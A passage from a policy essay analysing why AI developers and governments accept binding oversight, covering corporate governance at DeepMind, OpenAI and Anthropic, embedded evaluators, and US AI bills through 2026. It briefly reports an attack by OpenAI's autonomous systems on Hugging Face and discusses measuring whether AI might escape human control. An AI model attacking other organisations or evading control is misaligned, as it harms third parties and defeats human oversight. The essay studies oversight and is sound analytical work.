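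The paper proposes several safeguards. Signatories might have to show that they understand the agreement, and society could limit the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps to 10 percent. The parties could let a future AI model void the agreement if it judged that they had reasoned badly when they made it. They could also limit the agreement to certain resources or give it an expiry date.

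These guardrails suit private contracts better than a bargain over power, because the easier a deal is to correct, the less it protects the loser. The winner of a race will have a strong incentive to conclude that it reasoned badly when it agreed, so a generous voiding rule could let it escape the deal. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad deal, but Forethought acknowledges that the new terms would favor whoever was stronger by then, and that both sides might race to be in that position.

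### Overconfidence and broken promises

The model also assumes that the rivals agree on the odds. In practice, each may think it is winning and be as overconfident as the PRI was in the 1980s. With logarithmic utility, a deal can survive considerable overconfidence, because two equally confident rivals can still find one until each puts its own chance of winning above about 92 percent. At 95 percent, each will demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no deal is possible. If one side puts its chance at 99 percent, no deal is possible once the other puts its own above about 74 percent. With square-root utility, an even split fails if either side puts its chance above about 70 percent.

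The eventual winner may also break the agreement. An independent court limits a government from the start, but most of the sacrifice in Forethought's deal comes after the race, when the winner has to hand over resources that nobody can force it to share. A party that intends to defect gives up little by signing, so its rival can learn very little from a signature alone. Companies face a milder form of this problem. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with a huge windfall might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, objected that powerful parties have often dishonored earlier deals.

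Forethought's replies are all meant to prevent a moment when one side can safely defect. The rivals could grow at the same pace, so that each could still punish a small violation by the other. They could hand some decisions to AI systems that would enforce the terms even against the state that built them, or jointly build an enforcer stronger than either. Forethought is unsure whether these measures would work but is "more hopeful than not". That seems optimistic for a deal made early, when the enforcement technology would be least tested and each side would have to trust systems it could not fully inspect.

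### Sharing resources is not accepting oversight

Agreements to share future resources protect the loser's share, but they don't limit what the winner may do with its power, as binding oversight does. Two rulers could split those resources evenly and still have nobody able to stop either of them, which would leave their citizens no safer from surveillance or a coup than before. A company could donate its entire windfall while building AI that is secretly loyal to its chief executive.

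Resource deals and binding oversight overlap, because a resource deal needs someone to verify and enforce it. The jointly built enforcer Forethought describes would count as binding oversight if it could stop either state and neither could switch it off alone. That oversight might cover only how the resources were divided.

Oversight may also be easier for a strong rival to accept than an even split, because it can protect the loser without giving it half of everything. To extend Forethought's example, suppose a check takes 1,000 of the winner's 10,000 units and leaves the loser with 100 instead of 1. At even odds, the check is worth about 950 certain units to each side, compared with 100 for the unrestricted race. An even split would give each side far more, but a leader would reject it once its chance of winning exceeded about 92 percent. The same leader should prefer the check to the race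 until that chance reaches about 98 percent. These figures assume that the winner obeys the check.

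## When would AI developers bind themselves?

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, can lose power to a rival, its own investors or a government. Oversight protects the developer from a rival only if it also binds the rival. To protect itself from investors, the developer needs a charter or board that they cannot change.

A company that expects harsher regulation later might accept a moderate law now, but the law protects the company only if the next government cannot easily tighten it. Otherwise, the company may have helped set up the agency that later restricts it.

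A confident leader has little reason to accept any of these checks. It does not expect to be overtaken, investors compete to fund it on its terms, and it can hope to defeat each new bill. The reliable check from the earlier table is worth accepting when the chance of losing power is above about 35 percent. A challenger with a 60 percent chance of losing would gain about 13 units from it, while a leader with a 20 percent chance would lose about 8. The challenger therefore wants a check that works only if the leader accepts it too. It could in principle pay the leader to agree and still benefit, but competitors who strike such deals risk breaking antitrust law. A government can bind both without either's consent, which may be why some developers that fear their rivals ask for regulation.

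### Founders who feared their funders

The best evidence that people in AI companies think this way comes from their dealings with owners. DeepMind's founders sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014 and tried to keep Google from controlling what they hoped to build. Hodson investigated who was in charge in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

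Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a court would have enforced it. Futurism also reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and his original team controlled the ethics board. If so, the founders had protected themselves from Google without creating a body that could stop the founders themselves, which is closer to entrenching their own control than to setting up a neutral check.

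The founders then tried to make DeepMind independent of Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports, from a book by Sebastian Mallaby, that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards this. For three years, lawyers and bankers pressed Google to agree. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks.

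DeepMind's founders seem to have failed because they needed Google's money. DeepMind lost about $570 million in 2018, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than two years of losses at that rate. In 2014 the founders could still refuse to sell, but after the sale they depended on Google for salaries and computers and had little bargaining power.

Little of the independence seems to have survived. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, another co-founder. A council of insiders cannot protect DeepMind from its parent company, though Legg may well influence decisions. Google has never said publicly whether the 2014 agreement still applies.

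OpenAI's founders had a similar argument before they signed anything, according to emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and OpenAI's replies to it. In 2017, the founders concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money and discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk, then the main donor, wanted to run it. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly" as the board grew.

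That summer Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis reported that two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, seemed to insist on an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They would apparently accept Musk's control for the first two or three years if the agreement guaranteed that power would be shared after that. In September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He pointed out that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Hassabis could become an AI dictator, so it made no sense to let one of themselves become one. He also questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

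Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018. Nobody had granted the guarantee, but because Musk was refused control, the nonprofit's board remained in charge. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that it controlled.

This is close to insurance reasoning, because Sutskever and Brockman did not know who would end up in control and asked for limits that would apply to whoever did. But sincere concern for humanity explains the emails equally well, and the two motives are hard to separate when the feared outcome is a dictatorship that would harm everyone.

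The emails also show how fear of a rival can defeat a check on owners' power. In early 2018, Musk argued that OpenAI would certainly fail against Google without far more money, and suggested attaching it to his company Tesla. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft the following year. A developer afraid of losing the race needs capital, and investors usually want some control in return.

### Who can remove the overseers?

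OpenAI's nonprofit board had strong legal powers in November 2023. It chose its own members, so neither the chief executive, Sam Altman, nor the investors could dismiss them. Four directors were enough to remove Altman, and they did, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion.

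Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The board had bound him in the sense that he couldn't overrule it alone, but it gave way when the staff and the largest investor sided with him. The directors could have let the company collapse, but that would have left them nothing to oversee.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, and after talks with them it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Under the structure that took effect that October, the OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of the company but appoints and can remove its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

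This is formally binding oversight of the company's managers, but everyone on the foundation's first board after the restructuring, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The attorneys general are more clearly independent, since OpenAI cannot dismiss them and they can go to court if it breaks its commitments. But OpenAI accepted these limits because state officials could have blocked its plans, so its acceptance is only weak evidence that it wanted protection after a loss of power.

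Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, fits the insurance theory better. Anthropic's founders gave trustees the right to elect a share of the company's directors that grows in stages to a majority. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so investors who bought most of the company would still not control its board. The trust also limits the founders, since directors elected by the trustees could dismiss the chief executive.

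A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic has not said how large. The trust therefore binds any one executive or investor, but perhaps not the founders and the biggest investors together. Anthropic also picked the first trustees, one of whom, Paul Christiano, had worked with some of the founders at OpenAI. A critic could see this as entrenching the founders' outlook. It is also unclear whether the trustees could remove a popular chief executive, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. The trustees' legal position is no stronger than those directors' was, and Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

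### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators employee-like access, and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the findings and compares the evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside banks.

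Altman made a similar promise in September. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which involves four outside organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects others.

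| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot, with staff whom OpenAI approves |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Material in agreed sensitive categories, with Anthropic deciding what belongs in them | Confidential information, and employees' remarks that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |
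| What the evaluator can still disclose | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior.

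Many researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

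METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an outside reviewer with deep access may still be unable to publish much of its key evidence. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had seen only the company's internal report. In November, with far more access and no Anthropic veto, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, explaining that it did not want to help other developers move faster.

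The reason is plausible, and the change is probably partly due to METR having seen more secrets. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgment on the questions where the evidence matters most. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and some were unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

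None of these arrangements is binding oversight, because the evaluators cannot stop a release or impose a fine, and each works under an agreement with the company it evaluates. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. The comparison with bank examiners fails on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they report to an agency that can punish it.

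Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Evaluators who can publish unwelcome conclusions make it harder for a company to mislead the public, and expelling them would itself be news. Transluce's reports may also affect releases, since OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings and can halt a release. How much this matters depends on whether the committee will overrule management.

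Giving overseers more authority would not solve every problem. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A regulator can fine a bank for holding too little capital because the rules specify the required amount. AI evaluators have few comparable standards, so a company could often dispute their conclusions in good faith.

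AI companies have granted such access before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies were willing to do this, at least briefly, before the public alarm of the autumn, which counts against the view that their only motive was to repair their reputations.

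### What developers say about laws

A law can bind all developers at once, so it offers the protection from rivals that a company cannot get by binding itself. Developers' record suggests that most have cared more about limiting their own obligations than about gaining that protection. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk, who by then had his own AI company, supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

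In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was an extreme form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because it would have replaced them with no federal rules. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares companies' earlier requests to the Trump administration with what they or their lobbyists did about the moratorium.

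| Company | Request to the administration | Conduct during the moratorium fight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a purely voluntary national framework | Its chief lobbyist publicly backed preemption |
| Google | Preemption, with a national framework for frontier models | Shared a lobbyist who pushed for the moratorium |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's policy | Shared the same lobbyist; a group it funds bought advertisements |
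| Amazon | Complained about differing state laws | Shared the same lobbyist |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Shared the same lobbyist |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Its chief executive opposed the moratorium in The New York Times |

The divisions were slightly less clear than the table makes them look. Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. One lobbyist told Obsolete that the idea came mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the large companies wanted it but feared looking greedy.

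The moratorium was an attempt at entrenchment. It would have protected companies from future state governments without requiring them to accept any new check. It would also have bound states after their leaders changed. The law professor Gabriel Weil noted that a governor could often accept the federal money attached to it and commit the state for years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents thought the industry had alienated Democrats who might otherwise have helped it fight particular state bills.

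Anthropic endorsed California's next safety law, SB 53, which passed in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that followed certain federal or European arrangements as complying with state rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a political group that aimed to defeat the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that favors more regulation.

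OpenAI's position also changed. Altman urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, but by 2025 he doubted that lawmakers could keep pace with the technology, although he still wanted some rules for the riskiest capabilities. He may have changed his mind, but the political danger had also fallen after the 2024 election, and a company that wanted moderate rules as protection from harsher ones would have needed them less. Under insurance theory, however, a farsighted company should seek a moderate, durable law while a friendly government can write it. The push for preemption without federal rules suggests that most of the industry either didn't expect the political climate to turn or thought it could deal with that later.

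### Do smaller rivals pay the price?

Critics often explain a developer's support for regulation as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue this. As in other industries, regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance costs every company $20 million a year, a large company will hardly notice, but a start-up may have to close.

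The accusation that AI companies support regulation to hurt small competitors does not fit the recent laws very well. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so most start-ups are exempt from them. A company with that motive should oppose such thresholds and prefer a license that every developer must obtain. Altman proposed a licensing agency in his 2023 testimony, but only for models above a certain level of capability, and he also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies.

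Capture may also take subtler forms. Rules can be expensive for a large rival too, for example if it publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and so cannot supervise how people use them. Developers may also get to choose their own auditors. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) criticizes proposals, including a provision of the federal FRONTIER Act, under which governments would license private auditors but developers would select and pay them. Auditors would then compete for customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A developer might gladly accept such a check because it would look like oversight but impose little burden.

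### Liability, staff and reputation

Fear of lawsuits can also make developers more willing to accept an outside auditor. Weil describes a California bill, SB 813, that would have shielded developers from some claims if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The bill failed, but Connecticut has created a pilot in which certification will help companies in court without fully protecting them. A company might accept an auditor for this legal protection even if it doesn't expect to lose power.

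Weil instead proposes making developers carry ordinary liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm that a developer caused to others, so it would lose money if it underestimated the risk, and it could require safety improvements as a condition of cover. If the law required cover, this would come close to binding oversight, because a developer that no insurer would accept could not operate legally. But developers have little reason to buy it voluntarily. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so beyond that point a worse catastrophe costs its owners nothing extra. Weil acknowledges that the most extreme risks would also bankrupt the insurer and would need public oversight.

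Staff pressure has worked both for and against constraints on AI developers. In 2018 protests by Google employees over a military contract helped bring about the company's pledge not to build AI for weapons, which it dropped in February 2025. *why i left google deepmind*, by a former employee, describes a later campaign to keep the laboratory's commitment against supporting killer robots while the Pentagon pressed AI companies for deals without such restrictions. Nearly all the senior people the employee asked to act declined. At OpenAI in 2023, staff used their power against the board that oversaw the company. Employees can be a strong check when they agree, but they can't be relied on to protect an oversight body, especially if its decision threatens the value of their shares.

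Reputation is probably the main reason for the timing of the embedded evaluators. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, when the public was already worried about catastrophic risk. Anthropic and others had also signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside evaluators. A company in that position benefits immediately from an announcement, and benefits most if it can limit the arrangement later.

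Amodei gave another reason, closer to insurance against a rival. He presented evaluators as the key step in verifying any agreement among companies to slow down. Each company could then slow down with less fear that the others were secretly continuing at full speed. Anthropic started alone while using AI to speed up its own research significantly, so it does not look like a company that accepted a check because it expected to lose. A leader can still want mutual restraint if it thinks unsafe AI might destroy it too, as in the windfall model. However, Anthropic gave up relatively little by going first, because it can still redact what it considers most sensitive.

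The strongest case for the insurance explanation therefore comes from founders who bargained before they gave up control. Sutskever and Brockman asked for their guarantee before signing, and Anthropic created its trust while its founders could still set terms for investors. DeepMind's founders obtained their agreement at the sale and could not extend it afterwards. These founders made a lasting concession to limit whoever held power next, although they may have acted as much from conviction as from fear.

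Anthropic may soon provide a better test. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If Anthropic asks for evaluators that no developer can dismiss, backed by a regulator that could halt Anthropic's releases, reputation alone will be a much less convincing explanation for its support of oversight.

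## When would a governing party bind itself on AI?

Creating an AI regulator that companies cannot dismiss requires a law, and therefore a governing party willing to pass it. Such a law mainly limits the companies, and it often gives the government more power over AI. Insurance theory's prediction is clearest for laws that limit the government's own use of AI. A party that expects to lose should want to pass these laws while it still has the votes, because its opponents will inherit its surveillance tools and autonomous weapons.

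In the United States, a governing party normally needs the opposition's help to bind itself on AI. A president can restrict federal agencies by order, but the next president can revoke the order just as easily. A statute is much harder to undo, but passing one takes a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The governing party should therefore start work on a statute well before the election, while both sides are unsure who will win.

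A governing party has much more reason to accept a check that begins only after the election. The delay removes the first premium in the two-period rule, so the reliable check becomes worth accepting at a 17 percent chance of defeat instead of 35 percent. The discount factor also drops out because every loss and gain now falls in the next period, so even a short-sighted party should accept at that threshold. But the new body will have no record or allies when the successor takes office. If that cut the share of harm it prevents from half to a fifth, the threshold would rise to about 33 percent.

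### What Biden left behind

The Biden administration had good reason to think about defeat in 2024. Polls were close or unfavorable, and Joe Biden gave up his candidacy that year. The administration's AI policy rested on an executive order from October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and it directed the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies' use of AI.

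Those rules, issued in March 2024, did restrain the government. By December 1, agencies had to test any AI that could affect people's safety or rights and assess its impact, or stop using it. But an agency's own chief AI officer could waive the requirements, and the rules did not cover national security systems, which a vengeful successor could use to do the most damage.

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as unlawfully suppressing free speech or removing humans from the steps that carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The timing looks like insurance against losing the election, but the 2023 order had set a July deadline for the memorandum, so the date may reflect only slow drafting. The memorandum also urged agencies to adopt AI faster.

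None of this was binding oversight, because the president could withdraw it alone and no outside body enforced it. Only Congress could have made it last. In 2024 Democratic Senator Gary Peters and Republican Senator Thom Tillis proposed the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have put rules for agencies' use of AI into law. Another bipartisan bill would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body. Both cleared committee but went no further. Republicans controlled the House, so Democrats could not have passed either bill alone. Congress did add a statement to that December's defense act that AI should not compromise human control of nuclear weapons, but a statement of policy can't be enforced.

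The administration's treatment of a privacy bill counts more directly against the insurance explanation. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying personal data they would otherwise need a court order to get. AI makes such data far more useful for watching political opponents. The White House strongly opposed the bill, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same information, and the Democratic Senate never voted on it. Seven months before an election it might lose, the administration judged that keeping agencies' access to the data was worth more than protection from a successor's use of it.

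In January 2025, after its party had lost the election, the Biden administration published a rule restricting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and issued an order to build data centers on federal land. Neither limited what the next president could do with AI.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered a review of everything done under it. In May his administration said it would rescind the chip rule, and in July he revoked the data center order. The AI Safety Institute survived with a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and a narrower mission. The rules for agencies fared best. The budget office replaced them in April but kept tests and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses. One reason may be that laws from 2020 and 2022 required the office to issue such guidance, whoever was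 president.

### A trade between two losing sides

In October 2025 Dean Ball, who had recently left a post as an AI adviser in Trump's White House, drafted a federal law to override state AI laws. The Foundation for American Innovation published the draft as *Be It Enacted* (2025). About a week later the policy analyst Anton Leicht proposed a bargain around it in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, which comes closer to insurance reasoning than anything else written about American AI law.

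Leicht expected two camps to lose influence as AI became a mass political issue, because voters would care mostly about jobs and children. Accelerationists, who want AI to develop quickly with few rules, would find it harder to resist popular regulation. "Safetyists", who want rules against catastrophic risks from the most capable models, would gain ground on the accelerationists but become junior members of a coalition built around other causes. Their clauses would be the first dropped when a bill needed trimming. Leading the Future, the political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, could speed this up by attacking clauses that few voters would defend.

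Leicht therefore wanted the two camps to settle while both still had influence. Accelerationists would get federal preemption of a fairly broad range of state laws, and safetyists would get narrow but strong federal rules. He thought that copying California's SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to win over safetyists, and suggested at least light testing of models before release or some regulation of the largest developers as companies. He wanted a deal before the 2026 midterms, since a new Congress would be more polarized and a purely Democratic bill would probably fail in the Senate.

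The bargain is structured like insurance, in that each side gives something up because it expects to be weaker later. But Leicht feared that unions, child-safety groups and populist politicians would win out later, and they were not part of the bargain. Preemption would have stopped them from using state legislatures on some of the issues they cared about most. The deal is therefore partly entrenchment, although he left them free to seek new federal laws.

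Leicht also made a forecast to safetyists, which has so far held up only in part. He was right that accelerationists would become weaker. But he doubted that public alarm would ever produce strong rules on frontier models, even after warning incidents. By December 2026, it had produced three serious bills with such rules and no preemption. Safetyists who refused to trade in 2025 were being offered more a year later, without having to give anything up. His argument could still prove right, since none of those bills is law.

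### What became of preemption

Republican leaders first tried to get preemption without offering much in return. On November 20, 2025, they made a last-minute attempt to add it to the annual defense act, which Congress treats as must-pass (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*). They soon gave up. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

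Trump then ordered his advisers to draft recommendations for Congress, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists preemption of certain state laws among their aims, and CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* calls it the underlying goal. The framework was non-binding and placed no duties on the executive branch. It recommended barring states from regulating AI development but, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, leaving them free to decide how their own police and schools used AI. It would therefore have limited states' power to regulate AI while placing few limits on governments' own use of it.

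In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a bill resembling Leicht's trade. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it would also have put CAISI into statute, using text from the bill that had stalled under Biden. The sponsors argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the rules must "survive changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities". They wanted durable policy, and according to insurance theory, that is one of the things incumbents try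 to protect.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it. Legal researchers at LawAI considered it the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements increased with the size of the developer, and its national standards were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor.

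Preemption is an odd goal for a party that expects to lose control of the federal government, because it moves power from the states to whoever has that control. Such a party should want the states it governs to stay free to act. A permanent federal law with light rules could still serve the party by entrenching its policy, since opponents would usually need 60 Senate votes to replace the law. The three-year freeze offered little entrenchment, because if it had passed in mid-2026, it would have expired a few months into the next presidency.

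### Who holds power after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They will hold at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and hold the presidency under Trump until January 2029.

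On those figures Democrats can pass bills through the House alone but need up to six Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. They would then face Trump's veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which means about 35 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators if everyone votes. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*). But Congress can override a veto when the bill is important enough. Trump vetoed the annual defense act in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, with many Republican votes.

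The administration has changed its own position. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Another order followed in September, alongside the accord with AI companies. At the launch, Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary among its members. By early December the group had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

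These measures are as easy to undo as Biden's were. If the Republican Party feared losing the presidency in 2028 and wanted its approach to last, it should be trying to turn that approach into law. The closest bill comes from a Democrat, Senator Adam Schiff. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect make the administration's current practice permanent.

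Individual Republicans have gone further than their leaders. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI safety bill in September, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same week, Republican Senator John Kennedy prepared a bill to require an AI "kill switch". Neither bill had a date for a vote, and left-wing Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence didn't have one either, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

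### Three bills that bind companies

By December 4, three bills had become the main candidates for federal regulation of frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
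| What developers must accept | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | A license for each advanced model before release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

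The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three, and its oversight would be binding on companies. It covers models used only inside a company as well as public ones, and it would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, also proposes civil penalties.

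State laws would add a second layer of oversight, since the revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state rules. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised bill, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Keeping state laws in force is sensible protection for a party unsure of holding power in Washington, because a hostile federal administration could weaken CAISI but could not repeal California's statutes.

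The three bills mostly add to the federal government's power. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss, would decide whether a company may release its model. A president could misuse that authority to punish a developer that had refused him something, or to keep the strongest systems for his own officials. Democrats would be giving this power to a Republican administration for up to two years, which suggests that they fear unregulated AI more than Trump's use of it. A party mainly concerned with insurance would try harder to put the decision outside the president's control, for instance in an independent agency, if the courts would allow the agency to stay independent.

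Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. But it could make the bill easier for this administration to accept, because if Trump signed it after about July 20, 2027, most of it would begin under the next president. Menem let Argentina's judicial council pass on similar terms. The delay would also give the next administration a chance to repeal or defund the system before it had done anything.

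### Limits on the government itself

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that a perfectly reliable AI system would still be catastrophic in the hands of someone staging a coup. During South Korea's 2024 constitutional crisis, military commanders disobeyed orders that automated forces might have carried out.

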